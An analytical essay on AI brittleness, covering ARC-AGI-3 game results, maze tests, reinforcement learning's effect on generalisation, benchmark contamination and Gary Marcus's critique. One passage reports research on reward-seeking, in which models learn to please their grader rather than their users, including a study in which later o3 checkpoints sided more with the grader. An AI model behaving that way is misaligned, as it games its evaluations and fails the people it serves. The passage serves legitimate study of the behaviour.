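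The models also misidentified new games as familiar ones, including Tetris, Frogger and Breakout, and wasted moves following the wrong rules. Winning a level could also leave a model with the wrong rules. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions using the mistaken rule that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects, and the model never recovered from the mistake.

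The models' early difficulty may have come partly from the grids. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers rebuilt the logic of five public games using short strings of text. On the original games, people needed fewer steps than models, but the researchers did not find this advantage on the text versions. Because some of the puzzles are spatial, the researchers could not copy the games exactly, and removing the grids may also have removed some of the reasoning the games require.

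By September the situation had reversed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. A program that tries moves blindly could not do this. Astra kept notes in its own shorthand on where objects were, which control moved which part, and what to do next.

Practice on similar tasks may explain some of the improvement. The *ARC-AGI-3* report warns that developers can generate huge numbers of lookalike tasks and train on them. In its view, something like this happened, perhaps by accident, with the two earlier ARC tests. As evidence, it reports that Gemini 3, given grids of numbers, correctly took 3 to mean green and 6 to mean magenta, although the prompt didn't mention ARC or its colour code.

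A model could not solve the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games just by memorising the public ones, because the two sets share few mechanics. But practice on many similar games could teach a model how to explore games of this kind, and these scores don't show how far that skill extends beyond such games.

### What a model remembers between moves

The two columns of scores differ mainly in how much information the model kept from earlier moves. The standard harness keeps only the visible part of each reply. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private chain of thought after every move, so it had to work out the game again each time. It also lost its oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

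OpenAI then kept the past reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarises a long record. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. It finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first.

These settings contain no hints about the games, and human players remember their thinking from one move to the next, so the higher score is the fairer comparison with people. Chollet accepts such settings if they were not developed for the test and any user can turn them on, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He asks only that companies report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, although it still thinks a future general AI should manage with the standard harness.

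Astra's score depended more on memory than on reasoning effort. With reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 35.2% with the standard harness and 96.7% with the harness that preserved its state. At the maximum setting, its score rose from 62.7% with the standard harness to 98.6% with the state-preserving one.

A model's score is harder to interpret when its harness was built for particular games, because some of the insight may have come from the harness's designers. Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tested the harnesses on the others. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Neither game was among the original three, so the harness carried over to one of them, although the *ARC-AGI-3* report treats the result as evidence that engineered harnesses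 don't carry over to unseen games. The 97.1% score also shows that Opus 4.6 could read the grids well enough to play.

NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. The comparison is misleading, because the 30% was scored on the hidden games and the 100% on the easier public ones. ARC Prize had already shown that a program can score 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

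### Mazes with an unexplained switch

ARC-AGI-3 games differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to say why a model fails one and solves another. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) introduces MultiNet v2.0, a set of mazes that vary one mechanism at a time.

Each maze is a grid of between 8 by 8 and 14 by 14 cells, seen from above. The agent has to reach a goal using six actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, toggle and done. The prompt names the goal and the actions but doesn't explain what any object is for. The agent opens a door by standing on a key of the same colour, picking it up, going to the door and toggling it. It opens a gate by standing on a switch, which looks like a circle on the floor, and toggling the switch. The gate opens at once, wherever it is. Some mazes add useless keys and switches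 or dead ends, and some force the agent to use several mechanisms in order.

A program finds the shortest solution from any position by searching through every combination of location, direction, items held, and open doors and gates. This gives an exact measure of partial success. If d is the number of actions still needed, then

progress = 1 − d(at the end) / d(at the start)

An agent that starts 60 actions from the goal and stops 45 actions away has a progress of 0.25. Distance on the map would be a worse measure, because an agent can stand next to a goal that is behind a locked door.

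The researchers gave five models one attempt at each of 50 mazes. An attempt ended after three times the smallest possible number of actions, or earlier if the agent got stuck for 30 steps.

| Model | Mazes solved | Average progress | Share of the variation in progress that path length explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 0.18 | 11% |
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 1 | 0.18 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 | 0.14 | 21% |
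| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 0.34 | 0.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 0.45 | 2% |

The three older models did worse on mazes with longer paths, and none solved a maze that needed more than 45 actions. Path length hardly affected the two newer models. Astra solved three mazes that needed 77 to 85 actions, and Opus 5.5 solved four that needed 77 to 89. So small errors adding up over a long task were not the newer models' main problem here.

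The models struggled mainly with the switch. Of the 50 mazes, 35 had a switch and gate, and no model solved any of these. Of the other 15, Astra solved 11 and Opus 5.5 solved 7.

The actions they tried suggest why. Astra tried to pick up the switch 63 times, as if it were a key, and toggled the gate as if it were a door. It never toggled a switch while standing on it. Opus 5.5 tried to pick up switches 108 times and aimed 199 of its 200 useless toggles at a gate. The agent has only two actions for handling objects, so a model that stood on the switch and tried both would have found the answer.

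Opus 5.5 also had trouble with keys, which could be picked up only by standing on them. It tried 570 times to pick up a key from the next cell and only 7 times while standing on one. Picking up from the next cell is the rule in MiniGrid, the well-known set of maze tasks on which the researchers based their own. All eight of the model's failures in mazes without switches ended with it trying to pick up a key from the next cell. This resembles the old objection about small changes, since one altered rule in a familiar kind of game was enough to stop the model. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Opus 5.5 was trained on MiniGrid.

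### Did the maze test make the switch harder to understand?

The researchers deliberately chose a hard way of showing the mazes. They had first tried 12 versions of the set-up with three models on 15 other mazes, for 45 attempts per version. The models solved 27 when each picture came with a text description of the current state, but only 5, the fewest of any version, when they were given pictures alone.

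The researchers used only pictures in the main test so that the model would have to infer the effect of an action by comparing the views before and after it. They warn that the low scores apply only to this condition. They also note that Davide Paglieri and colleagues found images harder than text for models in BALROG (2024), a test of language models on six kinds of game. BALROG combines games with different rules and controls into one score, so that score can't show whether a model failed to learn the rules or failed at something else.

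Poor visual perception can't be the whole explanation, because Astra and Opus 5.5 aimed their actions at the switches and gates. They had evidently noticed these objects but misjudged what to do with them. But explaining the mechanisms in the prompt did not help in the trial runs, where the models solved 25 mazes with the explanation and 27 without it. If not knowing the rules had been the main obstacle in those runs, the explanation should have helped. The trial runs included text descriptions and did not include Astra or Opus 5.5, so they don't show whether an explanation would help the newer models with pictures alone.

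The models also had less memory than in either version of ARC-AGI-3. Each request was a new conversation containing the last three pictures with the actions taken, the current picture, and a list of what the mechanisms had done so far, but none of the model's earlier reasoning. Opus 5.5 received exactly the same prompt as on the previous move 472 times out of 2,599, so its repetition is less surprising. But the prompt did show that its recent actions had changed nothing, and a careful player would have tried something else. More history does not necessarily help, either. When the researchers kept three turns of conversation in the trial runs, the number of solved mazes fell from 27 to 15.

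No people tried these mazes, so we don't know how many would think of toggling a circle on the floor. The researchers acknowledge this and note that their conclusion rests on a single unfamiliar mechanism, drawn in one way.

These details may explain how Astra could master ARC-AGI-3 and still fail with a switch. ARC-AGI-3 grids reach the model as text, and Astra earned its near-perfect score with its past reasoning preserved. The ARC designers also removed familiar objects, whereas the mazes contain keys and doors that suggest how everything else should work. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), a study of people thinking aloud as they play ARC-AGI-3, calls for new tests that challenge such expectations.

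Two more runs would help separate the explanations. In one, Astra would get the switch mazes with text descriptions and its past reasoning. In the other, it would get the original pictures plus one sentence explaining the switch. If that sentence alone were enough for Astra to get through the gates, it would be clear that Astra had failed because it hadn't discovered how the switch works.

### New rules without new training

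The Atari network could not take on a new goal in Frostbite until a programmer wrote a new reward and retrained it. A reasoning model starts on an unfamiliar game at once and can learn from the results without changing its weights. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry that does this with an open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family. The agent makes a few moves to test a guess about the rules, then writes the confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts to files it can read later. The best version scored 75.56 on the contest's public leaderboard. Nobody trained it on the test games, although one of the selected entries used weights from earlier reinforcement learning.

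An older style of agent won a small preview contest in 2025, which was decided by three hidden games. The agent was a small network that used reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the screen, and it scored 12.58%. It tried as many actions as it could to find a winning combination, a method that can finish levels without understanding the rules.

Both kinds of system can get stuck, and the results look alike. The Amidar agents mostly stood still on an altered board, and 59% of Opus 5.5's last 30 actions before it stalled had no effect. But the Amidar agents had lost the ability to play, and because their policy was fixed, they could not learn anything more during the test. Opus 5.5 could still find its way around, but it failed to revise one mistaken belief about the key, despite having evidence against it in its prompt.

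### Can AI beat a new video game?

Julian Togelius and colleagues at New York University argue that current AI cannot learn the rules of an unfamiliar game. NYU's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* summarises their paper. They repeat the criticism that game-playing agents overfit. They also argue that language models play unfamiliar games poorly because the models learned from text and not from sequences of game states and actions. Language models that succeed at a well-known game often rely on custom software to interpret the screen, manage memory and carry out moves, and their performance drops sharply without it.

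The authors also propose that a general player should learn a new game in about the time a skilled person needs, perhaps tens of hours, without earlier exposure to it or massive simulation. They consider this far beyond current systems.

The ARC-AGI-3 results contradict part of this argument, though they were not written as a reply to it. GPT-6.2 Astra learned hidden games in fewer actions than people needed, and the software that helped it reach 99.9% was a general memory feature that contained no information about any game. Language models can also now build up knowledge as they play. The argument is right that performance depends on the surrounding software, as the 30-point gap for Astra shows, but most of what the software adds is memory.

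Commercial games provide weaker evidence. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol has finished Pokémon FireRed using only the picture on the screen. That run shows that a model can keep working towards a distant goal, but it shows little about learning new rules, because the web is full of Pokémon guides. The same model scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness.

A better example is Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after Sol's training data cutoff. Sol beat one of its randomised daily challenges, in a run that the business professor Ethan Mollick shared. But the game is a sequel, so Sol may have learned many of its rules from training data about the original, and we can't tell from one win how often it would succeed.

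None of this meets the standard that Togelius and colleagues set. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games have fixed, predictable rules and a narrow format. The games also wait for the player to move, and people who solved one typically took about eight minutes. A test of the NYU claim would need a long, newly made game that doesn't closely resemble an existing one, and both the model and skilled human players would have to start with no experience of it.

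## Does reinforcement learning cause the brittleness or reduce it?

Reinforcement learning is probably not the main cause of the brittleness. Models keep most of the accuracy they gain from it when someone changes the numbers in a problem, and they seem to handle changed rules better than models trained with supervised fine-tuning. The best evidence that it does cause brittleness is that long reinforcement learning runs on a small set of problems can leave a model unable to solve some problems it used to solve occasionally.

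### What a fair comparison needs

Researchers can test how reinforcement learning affects brittleness by giving a base model the same original and altered problems before and after the training. This comparison isn't useful for an Atari agent, which moves at random before it is trained.

The two versions should also get the same amount of computation when they answer, as in Apple's matched pairs, because a trained model usually writes more, and the extra writing alone can improve its answers.

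The prompt format can also distort the baseline. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that Qwen2.5 base models did much worse on maths problems when the prompt used the official chat format, which was not in their pretraining data. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought it up to the score it already had without that format.

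The choice of problems matters most. In *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms*, Vinitsky (2026) argues that scores on Atari or GSM8K matter only as evidence that the method will work on other problems. If the test problems were in the training data, the scores are weak evidence of that.

### Solving problems more often, but fewer of them

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after outcome-based reinforcement learning, giving them up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On the 2024 AIME, a base model with 7 billion parameters solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23.

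Training can raise a model's average accuracy while reducing the number of problems it solves at least once in many attempts. Suppose a model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 1%. In 256 attempts, it will almost certainly solve the first at least once, and it has a 92% chance of solving the second. If training raises the first rate to 60% and lowers the second to zero, average accuracy rises from 5.5% to 30%, but the model can no longer solve the second problem.

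The team then trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection. The table gives the results in percent.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
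| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 steps helped almost as much on new problems as on the training problems. After that, single-attempt accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems and by only 3 on the new ones, while pass@256 on the new ones fell by more than 4 points. This looks like the overfitting seen in CoinRun agents that trained on too few levels.

Shorter training hardly narrowed the model. Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, and all six produced a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model on MATH500, a different set of problems. One, Reinforce++, was slightly ahead on all three sets of problems. So the loss of coverage seems to depend on how long a model trains on the same material.

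Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. To check for this, the team read the solutions to the hardest AIME problems that each model had solved. They found at least one sound solution for five of the base model's six problems (leaving out one unclear case) and for four of the trained model's six. The pattern was similar in programming, where a guess almost never passes all the tests.

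Losing the methods behind its rare successes could make a model brittle if an altered problem calls for one of them. Hu and colleagues cite research by Nguyen and colleagues in which this kind of narrowing accompanied worse performance on questions unlike the training data. Losing a rare success on an unchanged problem isn't itself brittleness, though, and someone who asks a question only once is better off with the trained model.

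### Can reinforcement learning go beyond the base model?

Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what a model can do after reinforcement learning. They contrast this with Atari and Go, where agents that start from scratch can keep improving and discover strategies of their own. A language model has so many possible next tokens that it would almost never reach a reward by random exploration. It relies on its pretraining to produce plausible attempts, so it rarely tries anything that the pretraining makes unlikely.

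To test this, the team measured the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions and found it was about the same as for the base model's own more typical solutions. The test covered only two problems, so it can't establish that every solution was already in the base model.

They also found that distillation, in which a model imitates the written reasoning of a stronger one, did extend the range of problems a small model could solve. They treat this as a basic difference between distillation and reinforcement learning. But the stronger model in their experiment was DeepSeek-R1, which had learned to reason partly by reinforcement learning. They were therefore comparing a little reinforcement learning on a small model with imitation of a very large model that had undergone a lot of it.

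Later experiments have gone past the supposed limit. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that samples many answers to find the problems at the edge of a model's ability. A teacher then helps the model with those problems, and reinforcement learning consolidates what the model has learned. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. Because the teacher supplied outside information, the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning produced anything new by itself.

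Hu and colleagues also cite an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which trained models produced solutions that their base model did not. Hu and colleagues suggest that what a model learned before reinforcement learning may reconcile the two sets of findings. In experiments with artificial tasks, reinforcement learning carried over to unfamiliar problems when supervised fine-tuning had first taught the model the separate basic skills, but not when it had taught complete worked solutions.

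Scale may also matter. The 450-step run used about 460,000 answers (128 problems per step, with 8 answers per problem). *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Reflection AI's model Beam generated more than 100 million during its reinforcement learning, over 200 times as many. The smaller run is therefore poor evidence about any limit on the larger one.

### Gains that came from memory

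In 2025 several teams reported that Qwen models improved at maths even when the rewards were random or wrong. A random reward contains no information about which answers are right, so these models can't have learned mathematics from it. The same training did little or nothing for Llama3.1-8B.

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen had memorised the test, so they gave models the beginning of a problem and let them continue. One problem began "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest of the question, which was about powers of 2, word for word and solved it. Llama3.1-8B made up a different question and answered that.

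The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of a problem exactly after seeing the first 60% of it.

| Problem set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025 version) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given only part of each problem. On the LiveMathBench problems, which appeared after the model's release, it correctly answered 2%.

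Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems, such as long expressions with fractions and powers, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Rewards for correct answers steadily improved the model beyond their estimate of the base model's ceiling. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewards for wrong answers quickly made the model worse. This suggests that reinforcement learning can teach a model something when the reward reflects whether the answer is correct.

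They regard this as proof that the gains from random rewards came from contamination and not from Qwen's general strength in maths. The evidence is strong but not quite proof, because the new problems test exact arithmetic while MATH-500 tests a wide range of methods. A strong model might benefit from random rewards on one and not the other. New word problems like those in MATH-500 would have made a cleaner comparison.

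Contamination can also inflate base models' pass@k scores. A base model that has partly memorized an answer may produce it once in a few hundred attempts, and pass@k would count the problem as solved. But Yue and colleagues found the same crossover both with a Llama model and on programming problems published between August 2024 and January 2025, so memorization is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

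### What happens when the numbers change

Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025), in *VAR-MATH*, tested models before and after reinforcement learning on altered contest problems. They replaced fixed numbers with variables and generated up to five versions of each problem. One problem asks for the area of the region where

||x| − 1| + ||y| − 1| ≤ 1

which is 8. Replacing each 1 with a gives an area of 8a², so a model that remembers the answer 8 fails when a is 3 and the area is 72.

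The researchers scored the new versions in two ways. The loose score is the average accuracy over all versions, and the strict score counts a problem as solved only if the model solves every version. The table gives results, in percent, for problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competition (AMC).

| Model | Original problems | New versions, loose | New versions, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | 36.9 | 22.7 | 2.0 |
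| Oat-Zero-7B (after training) | 65.6 | 54.4 | 36.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (base) | 33.4 | 27.4 | 3.1 |
| SRPO-Qwen-32B (after training) | 86.7 | 73.9 | 51.5 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B (after training) | 92.3 | 85.7 | 69.8 |

Yao and colleagues recommend the strict score and conclude that some reinforcement learning methods rely on superficial shortcuts. But comparing the strict score with the original score is not a fair test of this, because the strict score can be lower even when changing the numbers has no effect on accuracy. A model that gets each version right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would score 90% on the originals but only 59% under the strict rule, which requires it to get all five versions right.

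The paper's abstract gives an average decline of 47.9% on the AMC problems for "RL-trained models", but that average covers all six 7B models in its results, including the base model, which had no reinforcement learning. The base model declined by 94.5%, and the other five declined by an average of 38.5%.

The loose scores are more informative. Oat-Zero was 28.7 points better than its base model on the original problems and 31.7 points better on the new versions. DAPO's advantage over its base model went from 58.9 points to 58.3, and SRPO's from 53.3 to 46.5, so even SRPO kept most of its gain. These models did lose accuracy when the numbers changed, but their base models lost a larger share of theirs.

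Training also made the models more consistent. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 22.7% of the new versions on average but solved every version of only 2% of the problems. Oat-Zero solved 54.4% of the new versions on average and every version of 36.8% of the problems. This fits the pass@k results, since a model that solves familiar kinds of problem more often will also solve more of them five times in a row.

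Memorised answers may have raised the base models' scores on the original problems and so exaggerated the drop in their scores. The researchers also did not give the base and trained models equal computation, so part of the trained models' advantage may come from longer answers.

### Changed rules and changed pictures

Changing the numbers in a problem doesn't change how to solve it. Tianzhe Chu and colleagues tested larger changes in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), which compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. In one task, a model had to combine the values of four playing cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. A version with pictures also changed the colour of the cards. In another task, the model had to navigate city streets, and the test changed how the directions were expressed.

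What the models learned through reinforcement learning carried over to the changed rules and pictures, whereas supervised fine-tuning made the models worse at them. Hu and colleagues report that reinforcement learning after fine-tuning can repair some of this damage, but not all of it if the fine-tuning has gone too far.

This is compatible with the finding by Yue and colleagues that imitation broadens the range of problems a model can ever solve while reinforcement learning narrows it. They tested models on ordinary problems, whereas Chu and colleagues measured what happened when the rules changed. Imitating a stronger model can teach a model new methods but still leave it dependent on the form in which it learned them.

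The changed cards are the more relevant test of brittleness because they resemble the altered Atari games. Reinforcement learning did better on them than the main alternative did. But the tasks were simple, with a single rule change, and success on them doesn't show that a model would cope with a larger change.

### Why varied training may favour general strategies

A mathematical account of how habits spread during training suggests why variety should help. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the change follows the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. In its simplest form, the equation is

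change in the trait's share = Cov(w, z) / mean of w

where z is 1 for an answer that has the trait and 0 for one that doesn't, w is the weight that training gives the answer, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if answers with the trait tend to get more weight.

Suppose that 20% of a model's answers include a check of the result, and that 60% of those are correct, compared with 40% of the rest. If training weights each answer by its reward, the covariance between checking and reward is 0.032 and the mean weight is 0.44, so the share of answers with a check rises from 20% to about 27%, even though checking itself earns no reward. A useless or harmful habit can spread in the same way if it happens to occur more often in rewarded answers. Soubki and colleagues found that the equation closely tracked the changes in language models during actual training.

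An agent that trains only on Pong can learn a trick such as following the opponent's paddle. If it divided the same amount of training among 100 games, it should learn a habit that works in all of them much faster than a trick that works in only one, because the habit would help in every attempt and the trick in 1% of them.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a similar framework and predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training will favour strategies that work across environments. If that is right, the roughly one million environments that Lambert describes as typical of current training should produce less brittle models than 2,000 maths problems do. The Procgen experiments with game-playing agents are consistent with this, since training on more levels improved performance on new ones.

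But a strategy that works across environments may not be skill at the tasks themselves. Every training environment has a grader, so a model could learn to work out what the grader rewards and produce that, which is called reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* finds that, in a toy model, reward-seeking becomes the dominant strategy if training is varied enough, and that more variety is needed when reward-seeking is rarer at the start.

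*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found some evidence of this in a real model, OpenAI's o3. The researchers took versions from different stages of a training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed whom it tried to please. Later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reported a replication with the open model Olmo 3 that found no such effect. Each result comes from one model, and the two models differ in many ways, so the effect may depend on the amount or kind of training.

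A reward-seeking model could do well on altered problems, large puzzles and new games because these tests all have graders. It might still fail a user who wants something different from what graders usually reward. To detect this failure, a tester would have to change the grader as well as the task.

### Why are the strongest models less brittle?

On the scrambled AIME problems, the frontier model GPT-5.4 lost far less accuracy than the open model Qwen3-30B. GPT-5.4's advantage could come from a better base model, more varied training, greater size or more computation when it answers.

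Computation is the easiest of these to test, because many services let the user set how long a model reasons. It matters a great deal for some tasks, such as the long sums that Sinha and colleagues set, but less for others. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored high on ARC-AGI-3 with reasoning effort set to "none". To measure how much of the gap on altered problems comes from computation, someone would have to test both models on the same problems with the same range of token limits.

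Model size alone doesn't explain some of the results well. In the VAR-MATH experiment, two 7B models, Skywork-OR1-Math and Light-R1, lost only 2.6% and 3.5% of their accuracy under loose scoring, compared with 7.2% for DAPO-Qwen-32B. But both started from a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, so some of their robustness may come from DeepSeek-R1, which is nearly a hundred times their size.

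There is direct evidence that what a model learns from reinforcement learning depends on its starting point. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compares two versions of the open model OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, when it had read about 0.1% more text. The extra text came from mid-training, a stage that uses higher-quality material. Both versions then trained on exactly the same answers with the same random rewards, but they learned differently. Hu and colleagues also cite research by Gandhi and colleagues in which base models that already tended to check their work and backtrack gained much more from reinforcement learning than those that did not.

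For frontier models, public evidence cannot separate the effects of the base model, size and training variety. Developers change all three between releases and usually do not disclose the number of parameters or the list of training environments. They also rarely release the version from before reinforcement learning. Even that version would not be a clean baseline because, as Lambert notes, mid-training now includes worked reasoning. Lambert doubts that a "true base model" with little ability to reason step by step still exists, even inside the laboratories. Some companies also train several specialist models and then train one final model to learn from them all, so part of the final model's skill may come from reinforcement learning on the specialists.

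Open models allow better experiments. Olmo 3 is available in versions from before and after reinforcement learning, so anyone could test both on the scrambled AIME problems. A more expensive experiment would train copies of one base model on 10, 1,000 and 100,000 environments, using the same total computation for each copy, then compare how much accuracy each loses on altered tasks.

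## Does brittleness show that a system is not general or not dangerous?

Brittleness alone does not show that a system is not general or not dangerous. A model that fails on an easy variant of a problem is unreliable there, but it may still have a general method that it carries out badly. An unreliable model may also be able to do harm.

The argument from brittleness to reassurance runs as follows:

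1. Reasoning models fail on easy variants of problems that they can solve.
2. A system with a general method would not fail on those variants, so the models have no general method.
3. Bigger models and more training of the same kind will not supply one, so this approach will not produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can.
4. Fears about very powerful AI are therefore premature.

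The first statement is a finding, though it holds less well for the best models of 2026 than for those of 2024. The rest are inferences, and a person can accept one and reject the next.

### Marcus on the limits of language models

Gary Marcus gave the argument its strongest form in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, published in June 2025, soon after Apple's puzzle study. He treats the models' failures on large puzzles as the latest case of a weakness he has described since 1998. He argues that neural networks generalise within the range of their training data but tend to break down outside it. In 1998 he showed this for an early type of network on simple maths and sentence-prediction tasks. A year later he reported an experiment in which seven-month-old infants extrapolated in a way that standard networks of the time could not.

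This history supports the argument better than one set of puzzle scores would. If the same weakness appears in very different networks over 27 years, it may come from the whole approach rather than from any particular model.

Marcus also points out that Herbert Simon solved the Tower of Hanoi with AI in 1957 and that first-semester students do it routinely. He concludes that if expensive models can't do the same, their chances of reaching AGI are "truly remote". He thinks other kinds of neural networks, especially ones that work better with symbols, may eventually succeed.

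Marcus made the case again in 2026, in *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed*, a post about a review of reasoning failures by researchers at Caltech and Stanford. He takes the review as evidence that close to a trillion dollars of spending has not solved the problem. But a catalogue of failures doesn't show how often a current model fails in those ways. To find that out, we need to run the same kind of test on successive models, and newer models have generally done better on such tests, for example on disguised planning problems.

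### Kambhampati's narrower claim

The other critic whose work Marcus thinks the Apple study confirms is Subbarao Kambhampati, whose group at Arizona State University tested o1-preview on planning problems. Marcus says Kambhampati has shown that a model's written chain of thought doesn't always match what the model does, and that a chain can look correct and still end in a wrong answer. Kambhampati thinks people are too quick to call this text "thinking".

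If a model's written thoughts are a poor record of its process, a sensible-looking chain of thought is poor evidence of real reasoning. The same problem weakens part of the case against the models. Iman Mirzadeh, a lead author on the Apple study, told Marcus that the models' thoughts showed a process that was "not logical and intelligent", but that inference would be unreliable too.

Kambhampati's conclusion is milder than Marcus's. He told Marcus that the models' failure to learn any single algorithm reliably "is not a complete deal killer on their use". In his view, they learn to approximate the steps of an algorithm over longer and longer stretches, so reliability is a matter of degree. In that remark he was discussing the models' usefulness, and he didn't mention AGI or danger.

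### Does failure mean that there is no general method?

The biggest weakness in inferring from a failure that a model lacks a method is that having a method and carrying it out are separate skills. On Koplow and colleagues' hidden-formula task, leading models could program a method but could rarely carry it out unaided when the calculation was long. The inference is more convincing when the method takes little work to carry out, as when a model gives the old answer to a problem whose numbers have changed.

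Another objection is that generality may be a matter of degree. People catch balls without solving the equations of flight, and most mathematicians work largely by intuition. A learner might memorise single cases first, then pick up shallow rules of thumb, and later find deeper ones that apply to more cases. If so, it isn't very informative to learn that a model uses rules of thumb. It is more useful to measure the range of problems those rules work on, which researchers can do.

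I think this objection is right about reasoning, but it leaves a practical problem that Marcus describes well.

Users may see a model solve the four-disk Tower of Hanoi and wrongly conclude that it has a general solution. Even a sophisticated rule of thumb can fail at a point that users can't predict.

### People fail at long lists too

Many people would also make mistakes on an eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, which Marcus himself calls the weakness in the Apple argument. Mirzadeh replied that his team was pointing out that the models failed even when the prompt contained the algorithm, and had never claimed that people have no limits.

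Marcus argues instead that AGI should combine human adaptability with the reliability of a computer, and that nobody wants a system that fails to carry the one when adding just because people sometimes do. He adds that people often fail because their memory is limited, which shouldn't be a problem for a model with gigabytes of it.

It is reasonable to demand reliability from a product, but a system could miss Marcus's standard and still be as general as a person, since someone who can't write out 255 moves without a slip still has general intelligence. The point about memory is also weaker than it sounds, because much of a model's memory holds its weights, which it can't use as scratch paper.

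In 2025 Marcus also doubted that models could make up for their weaknesses by writing code, because their code was unreliable. By 2026 that had changed, at least on the hidden-formula task.

### Earlier claims about what neural networks cannot do

Critics of the argument point out that people have announced fundamental limits on neural networks for about 60 years. In the late 1960s Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a single-layer network can't compute "exclusive or". They were correct, but the result doesn't apply to the multi-layer networks that researchers use now. From the 1990s to the mid-2010s, some learning theorists argued that neural networks can represent so many functions that they must be hard to train in the worst case. In practice, training usually went much better than that.

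Marcus's own tests have a similar history. In January 2020 he published a set of easy problems that defeated GPT-2, and concluded that it was time to consider investing in other approaches. GPT-3 could solve most of the problems. He then wrote 15 problems that GPT-3 got wrong, and GPT-4 could solve most of those. In early 2025 he found mistakes in tables about US states that the free version of ChatGPT had made. The reasoning model o1, which was already on sale, did not make those mistakes.

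This record is a good reason to doubt the next claim that a particular failure is permanent. It does not prove that the underlying weakness has gone, because developers may have trained on the published problems, and Marcus found new failures each time he looked. The record would look the same whether new models were failing less often or only failing on different problems. To find out which is happening, a tester would have to write new problems of equal difficulty for every new model and see whether the failure rate falls.

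A claim about a fundamental limit needs either a proof or a strong trend, along with a reason to think further research won't remove the limit. Failures on a few puzzles by models from a single year provide neither.

### Hundreds of open problems in mathematics

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, written by an unreleased model (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it solved or advanced roughly 9% of them. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), it fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. For 42%, OpenAI also supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing.

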